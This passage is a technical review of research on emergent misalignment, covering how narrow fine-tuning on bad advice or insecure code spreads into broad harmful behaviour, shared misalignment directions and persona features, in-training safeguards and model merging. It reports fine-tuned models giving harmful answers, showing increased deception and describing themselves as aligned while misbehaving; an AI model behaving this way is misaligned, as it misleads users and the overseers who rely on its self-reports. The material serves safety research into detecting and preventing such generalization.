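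The narrow solutions took three forms, each attached to layer 24 of the 48-layer model: a rank-32 adapter, a rank-1 adapter and a steering vector, which is one fixed vector that the model adds to its residual stream. The steering vector is perhaps the most instructive because it is the same for every prompt, whereas a rank-1 adapter has a factor a·x that could be close to zero outside medicine. If the steering vector changes medical answers and leaves other answers alone, the difference must arise in later layers, which respond differently to the same addition, so it cannot be seen by inspecting the vector alone.

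Each narrow solution has a broad counterpart of the same rank in the same layer, so neither rank nor layer can be used to determine whether an update's effects stay within the fine-tuning domain or spread beyond it.

### Loss, size and stability

Soligo and colleagues then looked for properties that might explain why ordinary training arrives at the broad solution. They rescaled each update to a range of sizes and measured the loss on the medical training data at each size. In all three forms, the broad solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one. It also typically did so at a smaller norm, meaning the update's length as a list of numbers. (In the three-number illustration, too, the shortest vector that fit the medical data leaked.)

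To test stability, they mixed noise into the trained weights x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

Here y is a random direction orthogonal to x, and ε sets how much of y to mix in. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. A third comparison used ordinary pre-training text. For a given norm, the broad solution changed the model's predictions on this text more than the narrow one did, which Soligo and colleagues take as a sign that the broad solution corresponds to a more significant concept for the model.

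The broad solution's lower loss is the most puzzling of these results, because a model that misbehaves only on medical questions should be able to fit medical data just as well. One possible explanation is that the narrow model has to recognize medical questions, and even rare misses can raise its average cross-entropy loss substantially. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the broad model always gives the bad answer's next word a probability of 0.6. Its loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. The narrow model gives that word a probability of 0.65 on the 95% of medical prompts it recognizes and 0.001 on the 5% it misses. Its average probability is slightly higher, at about 0.62, but its loss is 0.75. The 5% miss rate is doubtful, however, because a capable model rarely fails to recognize a medical question.

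The training objectives also offer a simpler explanation for the difference in loss. The narrow model is trained to minimize the medical loss plus a penalty, while the broad model is trained to minimize the medical loss alone. If both are optimized well, the broad model should reach a lower medical loss, whatever made it broad. The results on noise and pre-training text follow less directly from the setup, but Soligo and colleagues warn that their metrics lack strong theoretical grounding and that they have not tested whether the metrics predict how other models generalize.

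In the most informative experiment, the team took models that had already learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty, and continued training them on the medical data alone. Both the steering vector and the adapters reverted to the broad solution. Some movement was expected, because weights that balance two objectives usually shift when one is removed. But the models became broadly misaligned when they could have moved to another narrow solution with a lower medical loss. A model that passes a containment test could therefore fail it after a little more ordinary training on the same data. Adding the penalty to a broad model eventually produced a narrow one, which is less surprising because the penalty directly discourages breadth.

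### How overlapping features spread a change

None of this explains why bad medical advice and general harmfulness should be connected. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric answer in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. *Follow the Gradient* describes this answer as complementary to the account based on stability and loss. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) set out the general algebra of superposition in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, a paper on how fine-tuning damages general abilities.

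The superposition hypothesis holds that a model represents far more features than its residual stream has dimensions. A feature is some property of the text, such as being medical or being harmful, and each one has a direction fᵢ of length 1. The residual stream is then a sum of features at various strengths aᵢ:

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_kf_k

With more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be orthogonal. A later layer that reads feature i therefore picks up some of the others:

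fᵢ·h = aᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} aⱼ(fᵢ·fⱼ)

Now suppose that strengthening feature j, "bad medical advice," lowers the training loss. The reading fⱼ·h increases fastest in the direction fⱼ, so a gradient step of size η changes h to h + ηfⱼ. The reading of any other feature becomes

fᵢ·(h + ηfⱼ) = fᵢ·h + η(fᵢ·fⱼ)

When training raises feature j, feature i rises in proportion to its similarity to j. If "bad medical advice" and "harmful in general" have a similarity of 0.3, the general feature rises 30% as much as the medical one, even though the training data contains no example of the general feature.

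Training changes weights, not h directly, but the argument carries over. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the same step adds the rank-1 matrix ηfⱼxᵀ to W. On a different input x′, the reading of feature i then changes by

η(x·x′)(fᵢ·fⱼ)

So the leak is largest when both the model represents an unrelated prompt similarly to the training prompts and the harmful feature resembles the trained one.

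The same algebra permits a narrow solution, but it requires a longer change to h. If c is the similarity fᵢ·fⱼ, the shortest change that raises feature j by a fixed amount and leaves feature i unchanged is 1/√(1 − c²) times as long as the shortest change without that restriction. It is about 5% longer when c is 0.3 and 67% longer when c is 0.8. This linear sketch fits the finding that narrow solutions typically need a larger norm.

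Some evidence supports the gradient part of the account. *Follow the Gradient* compared the original insecure-code examples with 6,000 matched secure ones. For each example, it measured how closely its gradient aligned with the gradients of the fine-tuned model's own harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In a Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. These gradients come from models that had already learned to misbehave, so they are weaker evidence about what first pushed the models toward misbehavior.

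There is also evidence for the dependence on prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) measured how close 822 chatbot prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more "evil" the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the original models. Closeness reflects more than subject matter, however. In the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, were also closer to the training data. The insecure-code data showed no strong link between open-endedness and closeness, so open-endedness cannot be the whole explanation.

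Broad misalignment depends on format as well as content. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the substance, broad misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. This makes sense if the model generalizes from whatever its training prompts have in common, including their form.

Overlaps between features may also grow during fine-tuning. If two unrelated features each appear in one out of a thousand passages of varied pre-training text, they appear together in about one out of a million, so interference between them rarely matters. In a dataset of only medical questions, the relevant features almost always appear together. Chen and colleagues argue that training on such data merges features that had been nearly orthogonal.

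*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how orthogonality can break down during training. Its theory concerns harmless fine-tuning, such as on math problems, and assumes that safety depends on a small set of sensitive directions in weight space. The first gradient steps can be orthogonal to all of them, but the gradient changes as the weights move, and the curvature of the loss can bend the path toward the sensitive directions. Under the paper's conditions, movement along these directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time early in training, and the damage grows with the square of that movement. Doubling the training time would then multiply this lower bound on the damage by 16. The proof assumes that the original model is already optimal on every safety skill and that the curvature connects the task to the sensitive directions,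 so it shows how orthogonality can fail but not how often it does.

The geometric accounts do not explain why pre-training leaves bad medical advice and general harmfulness so close together in a model. Nadaf suggests that fine-tuning draws on a persona the model already represents, but Domingues and colleagues say the reason for such broad generalization is still contested.

### Other schedules and earlier stopping

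If a good narrow solution lay near the ordinary training path, training might reach it by a different route without any penalty. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a solution in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under 29 learning schedules, which set how the size of the training steps changes over time. Some schedules lowered the step size smoothly, some restarted it, and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

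They searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better score for broad alignment, and recorded the largest gap in score. A large gap would suggest that one run had learned the financial task at least as well as the other while becoming less broadly misaligned. On the 24 prompts from the original emergent-misalignment evaluation, the largest gap was about 16 points out of 100. But scores based on so few prompts are noisy, and the largest of many noisy differences tends to be big. On 320 questions about harmful behavior, the largest gap was only 1.5 points. Over those questions, training loss and alignment score had a correlation of 0.84, so runs that fit the financial data better tended to be more misaligned.

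The result makes it less likely that the broad solution is an accident of one training schedule. It doesn't rule out a narrow solution for this data, because changing the schedule changes the path of training but not the objective. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all their runs may have ended at the same minimum, and they tested only one model and one dataset.

Stopping training early has avoided broad misalignment in some cases. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and saved copies throughout training. Only two of the models became broadly misaligned with both random seeds. Across the seven runs that showed the effect, the last copy without detectable broad misalignment had learned 93% of the coding task on average. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, this point came at step 8 of 40. A narrow stage can therefore come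 before the broad one. This is compatible with the schedule results, since success on a task can level off while the training loss keeps falling.

With medical advice, however, all 12 models became misaligned on the main benchmark, on average after learning 39% of the task, and no saved copy had learned 90% of the task without becoming broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that reckless medical advice overlaps with benchmark questions about harm and safety, so they may have partly measured the trained behavior itself. Their criterion for a safe copy was also lenient, because it required only that the copy show no statistically significant difference from a model trained on secure code. Early stopping is easy to try, but it works only if the model learns the task before generalizing from it, which does not happen with some datasets.

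### Five safeguards during training

A company that sells fine-tuning needs a safeguard that also leaves ordinary customers' training intact. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, judged five on whether they prevent broad misalignment, allow the narrow behavior, preserve learning on harmless tasks and keep answers coherent:

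- A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original's.
- A feature-space penalty, called LDIFS, does the same for its internal activations.
- Preventive steering adds an "evil" vector to the activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant. It can leave misbehavior that reappears under certain prompts.
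- Interleaving mixes in examples of good behavior, equal here to 5% of the training data.

They also developed Interleaving++, a selective form of interleaving that favors examples whose good answers are much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned one. It leaves out refusals because they had made the fine-tuned models less coherent. The misaligned models used for selection came from other domains, so the method did not require seeing the harmful dataset in advance.

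The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The three columns for misaligned and incoherent answers show averages over models fine-tuned on bad code, legal, medical and security data. The last column shows the average score on harmless algebra problems in which the arithmetic symbols have swapped meanings.

| Safeguard | Misaligned, general questions (%) | Misaligned, training domain (%) | Incoherent, general questions (%) | Swapped-symbol algebra (%) |
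|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 | 34.0 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 35.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 | 35.6 |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 | 33.9 |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 | 35.7 |

Interleaving++ comes closest to containment, removing about 95% of the broad misalignment and keeping all of the narrow misalignment. Preventive steering did slightly better on general questions but suppressed much of the trained behavior. It also failed badly in reinforcement learning on grade-school math, where accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a safeguard but fell to 38% with steering at the strength used in the table.

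The KL penalty looks poor here partly because Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the fine-tuning data, where it opposed the behavior being trained. Soligo and colleagues computed it on other domains and kept the narrow behavior. A penalty therefore has to target the unwanted generalization. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found something similar when training one model on another's outputs. A strong KL penalty cut misaligned answers from 29.6% to 3.6% but lowered task accuracy from 99.9% to 87.6%. A penalty only on excessive drift along the unwanted trait's direction cut misaligned answers to 6.5% without reducing accuracy.

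The success of interleaving conflicts less than it seems to with the failure of data mixing in the experiment by Soligo and colleagues. Random interleaving reduced misalignment in general answers but still left 4.4% of them misaligned after medical fine-tuning. The added data also differed. Soligo and colleagues mixed in good advice from other domains, while Kaczér and colleagues used a broad collection of everyday requests.

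Whether Interleaving++ achieved containment depends on which model it is compared with. Before fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time, and every fine-tune with Interleaving++ exceeded that rate. Compared with a harmless fine-tune on the same kind of data, the code model was contained, with 0.3% misaligned answers against 1.3%, but the medical model was not, with 1.5% against zero. These figures come from single runs on eight questions, each in three formats, so small differences mean little. In the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the same 5% of added data reduced the average share of misaligned general answers from 30.3% to 4.5%.

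*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) concludes from the comparison that no method fully keeps the narrow misbehavior while preventing the broad kind, which seems right for these safeguards at these settings. In its own experiments, removing 20% of the harmful examples lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which examples the researchers removed.

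## Whether different fine-tunes share one misalignment direction

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. One possible reason is that all three fine-tunes shift the model's activations in the same direction, toward something harmful that the original model could already represent. Researchers broadly agree that some fine-tunes do this, but they disagree about how common it is. If it is common, two fine-tunes with unrelated weight changes could still have the same effect on behavior.

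### Extracting and testing a direction

A misalignment direction is a direction in the residual stream along which misaligned answers differ from aligned ones. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, extracted one from each of three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They took 50 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer, and ran the fine-tuned model over both. At a given layer, they averaged the residual stream over the words of each answer. If mᵢ is the average for the misaligned answer to prompt i, and gᵢ the average for the aligned one, the direction is the mean difference

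v = (1/50) Σᵢ (mᵢ − gᵢ)

Dividing v by its own length gives a vector v̂ of length 1.

Anything that consistently distinguishes the two sets of answers ends up in v, and Haseeb and Tahir warn that this may include content or style. Researchers therefore check whether the direction controls behavior. They can add it, replacing an activation h with h + αv̂ for some strength α. They can also ablate it, which removes the part of h that lies along it:

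h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

If the direction controls misalignment, adding it to the original model should produce harmful answers, and ablating it from the fine-tuned model should reduce them. In a transfer test, researchers extract the direction from one fine-tune and add or ablate it in another. These tests need a random direction as a control, since a large enough disturbance to the activations can change a model's answers by itself.

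A quicker comparison is the cosine between the directions from two fine-tunes. In Qwen2.5-14B, whose residual stream is 5,120 numbers wide, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.014, so even 0.2 would be far above chance. But exceeding chance isn't enough to show a shared misalignment direction, because two fine-tunes of one model share nearly all their computation, and their directions could be similar even if the fine-tuning had changed very little.

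High cosines also don't guarantee that a direction will work elsewhere. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined function vectors, which are activation vectors that make a model carry out a particular task. Across models, the correlation between the cosine of two vectors and successful transfer ranged from −0.20 to 0.13. In one Llama model, 4,616 pairs had a cosine above 0.8 but a transfer accuracy below 40%. Function vectors are not misalignment directions, but the result is a good reason to give transfer tests more weight than cosines.

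### The 2025 convergence result

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on nearly the same misalignment direction. Nadaf adds that the cosines between pairs of directions exceeded 0.8 in all but four layers. Ablating one layer's direction throughout the model reduced one fine-tune's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Ablating the same direction in fine-tunes trained on other data with other adapter settings removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment.

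Those transfer results are the strongest evidence for a shared direction, because similar-looking vectors alone would not produce them. Nadaf points out, however, that every fine-tune in the comparison was a LoRA adapter on the same released model. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether unrelated models would converge. Soligo and colleagues also allowed that the full representation might have more than one dimension, even though removing a single direction worked so well.

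### Further evidence for shared structure

Nadaf measured convergence against a stricter baseline, using the three published adapters for medical, financial and sports advice. After removing a common component from the shifts that the adapters cause in the residual stream, Nadaf found a sharing index of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.94 across 24 layers). Random adapters of the same form scored 0.11. Because the random adapters modify the same model, this comparison addresses much of the concern that a shared starting point explains the convergence.

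A behavioral measurement supported the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Nadaf measured the margin between the log-probability a model assigns to a misaligned answer and the log-probability it assigns to an aligned answer of similar length. Fine-tuning on financial data raised this margin by 51 nats (units of natural logarithm) on medical questions, and fine-tuning on medical data raised it by 11 nats on financial questions. These increases are totals over whole answers. For a 100-word answer, for example, a 51-nat increase would multiply the probability of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one by about 1.7 per word.

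Harmless training can also cause large changes in log-probability. In a related experiment, Nadaf found that training on a harmful mixture of four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 nats, while training on a harmless mixture raised it by 115. Yet the judge marked 26.9% of the harmful model's answers as misaligned, compared with 1.0% of the harmless model's. Figures such as 51 and 11 nats are therefore weak evidence without a harmless fine-tune for comparison.

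Nadaf also looked for shared structure before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the original model on the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Repeating this in four domains gave four small subspaces with an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces. The code subspace fit the shared core almost as fully as the sports subspace did.

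This overlap partly reflects the method, because the contrast between reckless and cautious speakers was much the same in every domain. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801. But the persona core overlapped little with the style core (0.182), and Nadaf's interventions suggest that the persona core helps cause misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found shared structure in GPT-4o by a different method. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after harmful fine-tuning, then steered the model with the top 1,000. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations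 from morally questionable characters.

Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In a comparison that included models trained on insecure code, the feature's activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. Wang and colleagues ranked features by averaging over nine misaligned models, which favors features the models share, but they found that a single misaligned model was enough to identify the most relevant features.

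### Shared attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the same parts of the model produce the misalignment direction in different fine-tunes. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original, then measured how far the activation at layer 23 turned toward that fine-tune's misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes (medical, financial and sports). If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number of heads in all three lists would be less than 0.001.

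The rankings could instead be related because the three heads, which are all in layers 18 and 21, shortly before the measurement point, respond strongly to any fine-tuning. Ranking the heads for a harmless fine-tune would test this.

The next experiment is more convincing. Haseeb and Tahir restored the original outputs of each fine-tune's top five heads while the model generated answers, and compared the effect with that of restoring random heads from the same layers.

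| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers (%) | With top five heads restored (%) | With random heads restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

They then transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads between fine-tunes. For each target model, they measured how strongly it preferred a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one. Let S be this preference with the target's own heads, S₀ with the original model's heads, and S′ with heads from another fine-tune. The fraction of the effect that the transplant recovers is

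R = (S′ − S₀) / (S − S₀)

A value of 1 means that the transplanted heads have the same effect as the target's own. The averages ranged from 0.59, for medical heads in the financial model, to 1.19, for sports heads in the medical model. So the heads are partly interchangeable, at least on this test, which used only nine pairs of answers, all generated by the medical model. The test did not measure whether transplanted heads change what a model writes freely.

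### Shared directions with different behavior

Two fine-tunes whose misalignment directions have a cosine of 0.8 could still misbehave in noticeably different ways. Suppose each direction has length 1 and is the sum of a common part and an unrelated part of its own. For the cosine to be 0.8, the common part must have length √0.8, or about 0.89, which leaves each direction with an unshared part of length √0.2, or about 0.45.

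Wang and colleagues found differences between fine-tunes alongside the shared toxic persona feature. Training on obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Training on insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern of features and behavior, with more talk of control and privacy violations and less harmful advice. Adding the toxic persona feature led the model to recommend illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full behavior of any fine-tune.

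Models can also share a direction for harmful answers while differing in how they describe themselves. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on six harmful datasets. The directions for harmful answers in the medical, financial and sports models had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.81. The legal and security models' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with each other and 0.70 to 0.72 with the medical model's.

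The researchers also asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The medical, financial and sports models chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. The legal, security and insecure-code models always chose the aligned description, although the legal and security models gave harmful answers about as often as the others.

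A classifier trained to recognize harmful answers from one model's activations worked better than chance on every other model, including the insecure-code model. But all six models answered the same 350 questions, so the classifier may have partly learned which questions tend to draw harmful answers.

Domingues and colleagues found similar variety in a much larger collection of 104 model and dataset combinations, across eight kinds of misbehavior. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical overall misalignment rates on the usual eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehavior, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Many pairs involved different base models, so the training data is not the only source of these differences. Still, deception showed the largest increase in nine of the 13 datasets.

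### The insecure-code counterexample

Li and colleagues tested the convergence claim on data unlike the three advice datasets. They extracted directions from fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Their training data included insecure code, harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences (such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos), and medical and aesthetic examples rewritten as programming tasks. The table gives the cosines between directions from fine-tunes of the same model.

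| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical and aesthetic | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical and medical as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical and aesthetic as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

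The medical and financial directions are about as similar as the 2025 result would predict, but the medical and insecure-code directions are unrelated at every layer.

In a transfer test, the Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. A defender who assumed that both models shared one direction could therefore have more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers.

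This is strong evidence against the idea that one direction can be ablated from any fine-tune to make it safer. It is weaker evidence that the insecure-code direction has nothing to do with misalignment in the medical model. Ablation sets the component h·v̂ to zero, and that component can start out negative. If it were −2, ablation would add 2v̂, which would push the model toward misalignment if v̂ were a misalignment direction there too. Removing v̂ might also have damaged something the medical model needs to answer safely. Measuring the sign of h·v̂ and ablating a random direction for comparison would help separate these explanations.

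### Data format and fine-tuning method

The three datasets behind the 2025 result share a format as well as bad intent. In each, a user asks for advice and an assistant gives it. In the insecure-code dataset, the user instead asks the assistant to complete a program. If misalignment directions partly encode the format, fine-tuning on the three advice datasets would produce similar directions, while fine-tuning on insecure code would produce a different one.

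The rewritten datasets test this fairly directly. Changing the content from medical advice to aesthetic preferences while keeping a conversational format gave a cosine of 0.80 with the medical direction. Keeping the medical content but changing the format to code gave 0.46, and changing both gave −0.12. Changing the format alone therefore had a larger effect than changing the content alone, but content still mattered, because the cosines for the two code versions differed greatly.

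Broad misbehavior seems to follow a similar pattern, since it fell by about half when Li and colleagues changed the format, as described earlier. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the subject separately from the kind of task, such as tutoring or critique. Misalignment often remained strong when only the subject changed, but it fell sharply when the task changed, even between similar subjects. If prompts on an unrelated subject also differ in form from the training data, a low rate of misalignment could therefore reflect the change of form rather than limited spread across subjects.

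The fine-tuning method might also explain part of the disagreement. The 2025 study, Nadaf, Weckauff and colleagues, and Haseeb and Tahir all examined LoRA adapters, while Li and colleagues updated all the weights. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5 models on code and found that LoRA moved activations toward a misalignment persona at every rank, though less at higher ranks. Full fine-tuning moved them away from it in all four runs. A shift away from the persona would fit the idea that ablation pushed the medical model toward misalignment, but it does not by itself make h·v̂ negative.

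Full fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues used it for all their models and still found a cosine of 0.77 between the medical and financial directions. The directions diverged when they changed the data. The best reading for now is that fine-tunes of one model on similarly formatted bad advice converge, and that the shared part shrinks, and may disappear, when the format changes. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o is the main reason to think some of the shared part can survive a change of format.

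### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is better understood as generalization from particular data than as a switch to an evil persona. Their main evidence, described earlier, is that harmfulness tends to fall as prompts get further from the training data, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73.

To calculate the correlation of −0.73, the researchers sorted prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and averaged the harmfulness scores in each group. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual prompts. The researchers also chose the layer with the best correlation, though the relationship held across many layers. A single prompt's distance is therefore likely to predict its harmfulness score much less reliably than −0.73 suggests.

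Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question hardly affects its meaning, but it could change the harmfulness score by more than 50 points out of 100. Distance barely predicted these changes, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12 for three models. The usual misalignment direction predicted them well for one model (0.69) but not for another (−0.06). A direction fitted separately to each fine-tune's harmfulness scores was more consistent, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.75.

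To compare fine-tuning with a deliberate change of persona, Li and colleagues told the original models to act evil or showed them eight examples of evil answers. Across four models, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code, −0.08 with the evil instruction and 0.43 with the examples. Fine-tuning therefore has a different effect from telling a model to be evil on every prompt.

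This distance effect is compatible with a shared misalignment direction. The strength of an adapter's effect depends on the input, so several fine-tunes could push activations in the same harmful direction, each most strongly on prompts that resemble its own training data. Distance would then predict how strongly a prompt is affected, even though the direction is shared. Because the distance result fits either view, the evidence against a shared direction comes from the low cosines and the failed ablation.

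### One effect from separate weight changes

When fine-tunes do converge, separation between their weight changes gives little reason to expect separate behavior. The updates in the earlier two-adapter illustration wrote the same harmful vector in response to different input features. Updates can also write different vectors that later layers turn into the same effect.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the residual stream has three numbers, and the third controls how harmful the answer is. A medical adapter writes (1, 0, 0), and a financial adapter writes (0, 1, 0). These vectors are orthogonal, so the weight updates are too, whatever inputs the adapters respond to. A later layer then adds twice the sum of the first two numbers to the third. The results are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), which are equally harmful and have a cosine of 0.8. Comparing only the adapters would give a cosine of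 zero.

Something like this seems to happen in real models. According to Nadaf's account of the 2025 study, the vector written by a rank-1 adapter had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction. Removing that direction from the adapter's update reduced misalignment only from 17% to 13%, so the adapter did not depend on writing it directly. By layer 40, the resulting differences in activations reached a cosine of 0.42 with the misalignment direction. Soligo and colleagues concluded that the adapter still needed this direction in the residual stream to cause misalignment later in the model.

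Fine-tuning on similar ordinary skills can also produce dissimilar weight updates. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) compared LoRA updates for GSM8K and SVAMP, two collections of math word problems. Updates trained independently had cosine similarities near zero, even though the tasks are closely related. Adding a penalty that encouraged alignment moved the updates into a shared subspace, so the tasks do not require dissimilar updates.

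Some measures of the weights find overlap between harmful fine-tunes. Nadaf cites a 2025 study by Arturi and colleagues in which fine-tunes on different narrow tasks changed overlapping low-rank subspaces. The cosines between updates can still be low, because two updates can lie in the same subspace and be orthogonal, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are in a plane. Overlap suggests that fine-tunes may have shared effects, but a lack of overlap would not rule them out, because later layers could turn different changes into similar behavior.

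### Different directions without containment

Two fine-tunes can cause misbehavior beyond their training domains along different directions, so a lack of convergence is not evidence of containment. The medical and insecure-code directions in Olmo have a cosine of −0.04, yet the medical model's 4.48% misalignment rate was measured on general questions, not medical ones. The four models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code had an average harmfulness score of 27.7 out of 100 on 2,000 randomly chosen chatbot prompts.

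The distance result doesn't establish containment either, because it describes a gradual decline with no boundary at the edge of the training domain. Prompts that are closest to the training data in the model's activations may be about a different subject. A request for dinner ideas may be closer to a medical advice dataset than a technical question about drug chemistry is, because it asks for advice. If so, a model could pass a test on distant prompts and still give harmful answers to everyday requests for help.

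## What merging shows about trained and untrained misbehavior

When two fine-tuned models are merged and the result can do both tasks, this suggests that each task has its own place in the weights. Merging is probably the most common practical evidence for such separation. But merging studies have mostly scored the skills that each fine-tune was meant to teach. Zhou and Rodolà also scored the broad misbehavior that nobody had trained directly, and found that it survived merging under different conditions from the narrow misbehavior.

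### Why clean merging suggested compartments

The idea goes back to Ilharco and colleagues, who could add and subtract task vectors much like separate parts. They could also build new vectors by analogy. When task A relates to task B as task C relates to task D, the vector

τ_new = τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A)

improves the model on task D, even with little or no data for that task. Parts that people can add, remove and recombine look a lot like compartments.

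The analogy result counts against strict compartments. None of the three vectors comes from training on task D, yet combining them changes how the model performs it. If each vector changed outputs only on its own task's inputs (weight disentanglement), combining them would not change the model's outputs on D. Favero also points out that disentanglement is a property of a model's outputs, not its task performance, so a merged model's good accuracy doesn't establish it.

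Successful merging has a simpler explanation, which is that fine-tunes of one model usually stay close together in weight space. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* gives a standard bound for averaging two models. If the constant M limits how sharply the loss ℓ can curve, then

ℓ((θ₁ + θ₂)/2) − ½[ℓ(θ₁) + ℓ(θ₂)] ≤ (M/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Averaging two nearby models therefore can't raise the loss much, whatever behavior their updates produce. Two copies of the same broadly misaligned model would merge with no increase in loss, since the right-hand side would be zero.

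### Larger models and larger merges

In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav and colleagues (2025) merged up to eight specialist models at sizes from 1 billion to 64 billion parameters. Larger models merged better and could be combined in greater numbers, and the choice among four merging methods mattered less. These results made the compartment reading more appealing, since a larger model might have more room in its weights to keep each skill in its own place.

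The same study tested merged models on tasks that none of the specialists had trained on. Merging consistently improved generalization, and merges of eight large specialists often generalized better than a single model trained on all the specialists' tasks. This counts against the compartment reading, because the updates must have affected inputs outside their own domains.

Later work supports part of the claim about size. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merged models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, combining up to nine specialists. For a model of size N and k specialists, the average prediction loss closely followed

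E[loss] = L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b)

Here b is a small constant, and L∞(N) is the loss that remains no matter how many specialists are merged. This remaining loss falls as models grow. Most of the improvement from adding specialists came from the first five or six.

Their explanation for the curve relies on averaging. Write specialist i's task vector as μ + δᵢ, where μ is the part that all the specialists share on average and δᵢ is the rest. The average of k such vectors is

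μ + (δ₁ + … + δ_k)/k

The shared part keeps its full strength, while each specialist's distinctive part shrinks to 1/k of its original size. The distinctive parts behave like noise whose variance falls as 1/k, which gives the curve its shape. As Wang, Gu and colleagues note, this mechanism doesn't depend on the tasks. A smooth merging curve can therefore arise without compartments, and merging many specialists favors whatever they have in common. These specialists probably had a lot in common, since they covered mathematics, science and code, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions they trained on.

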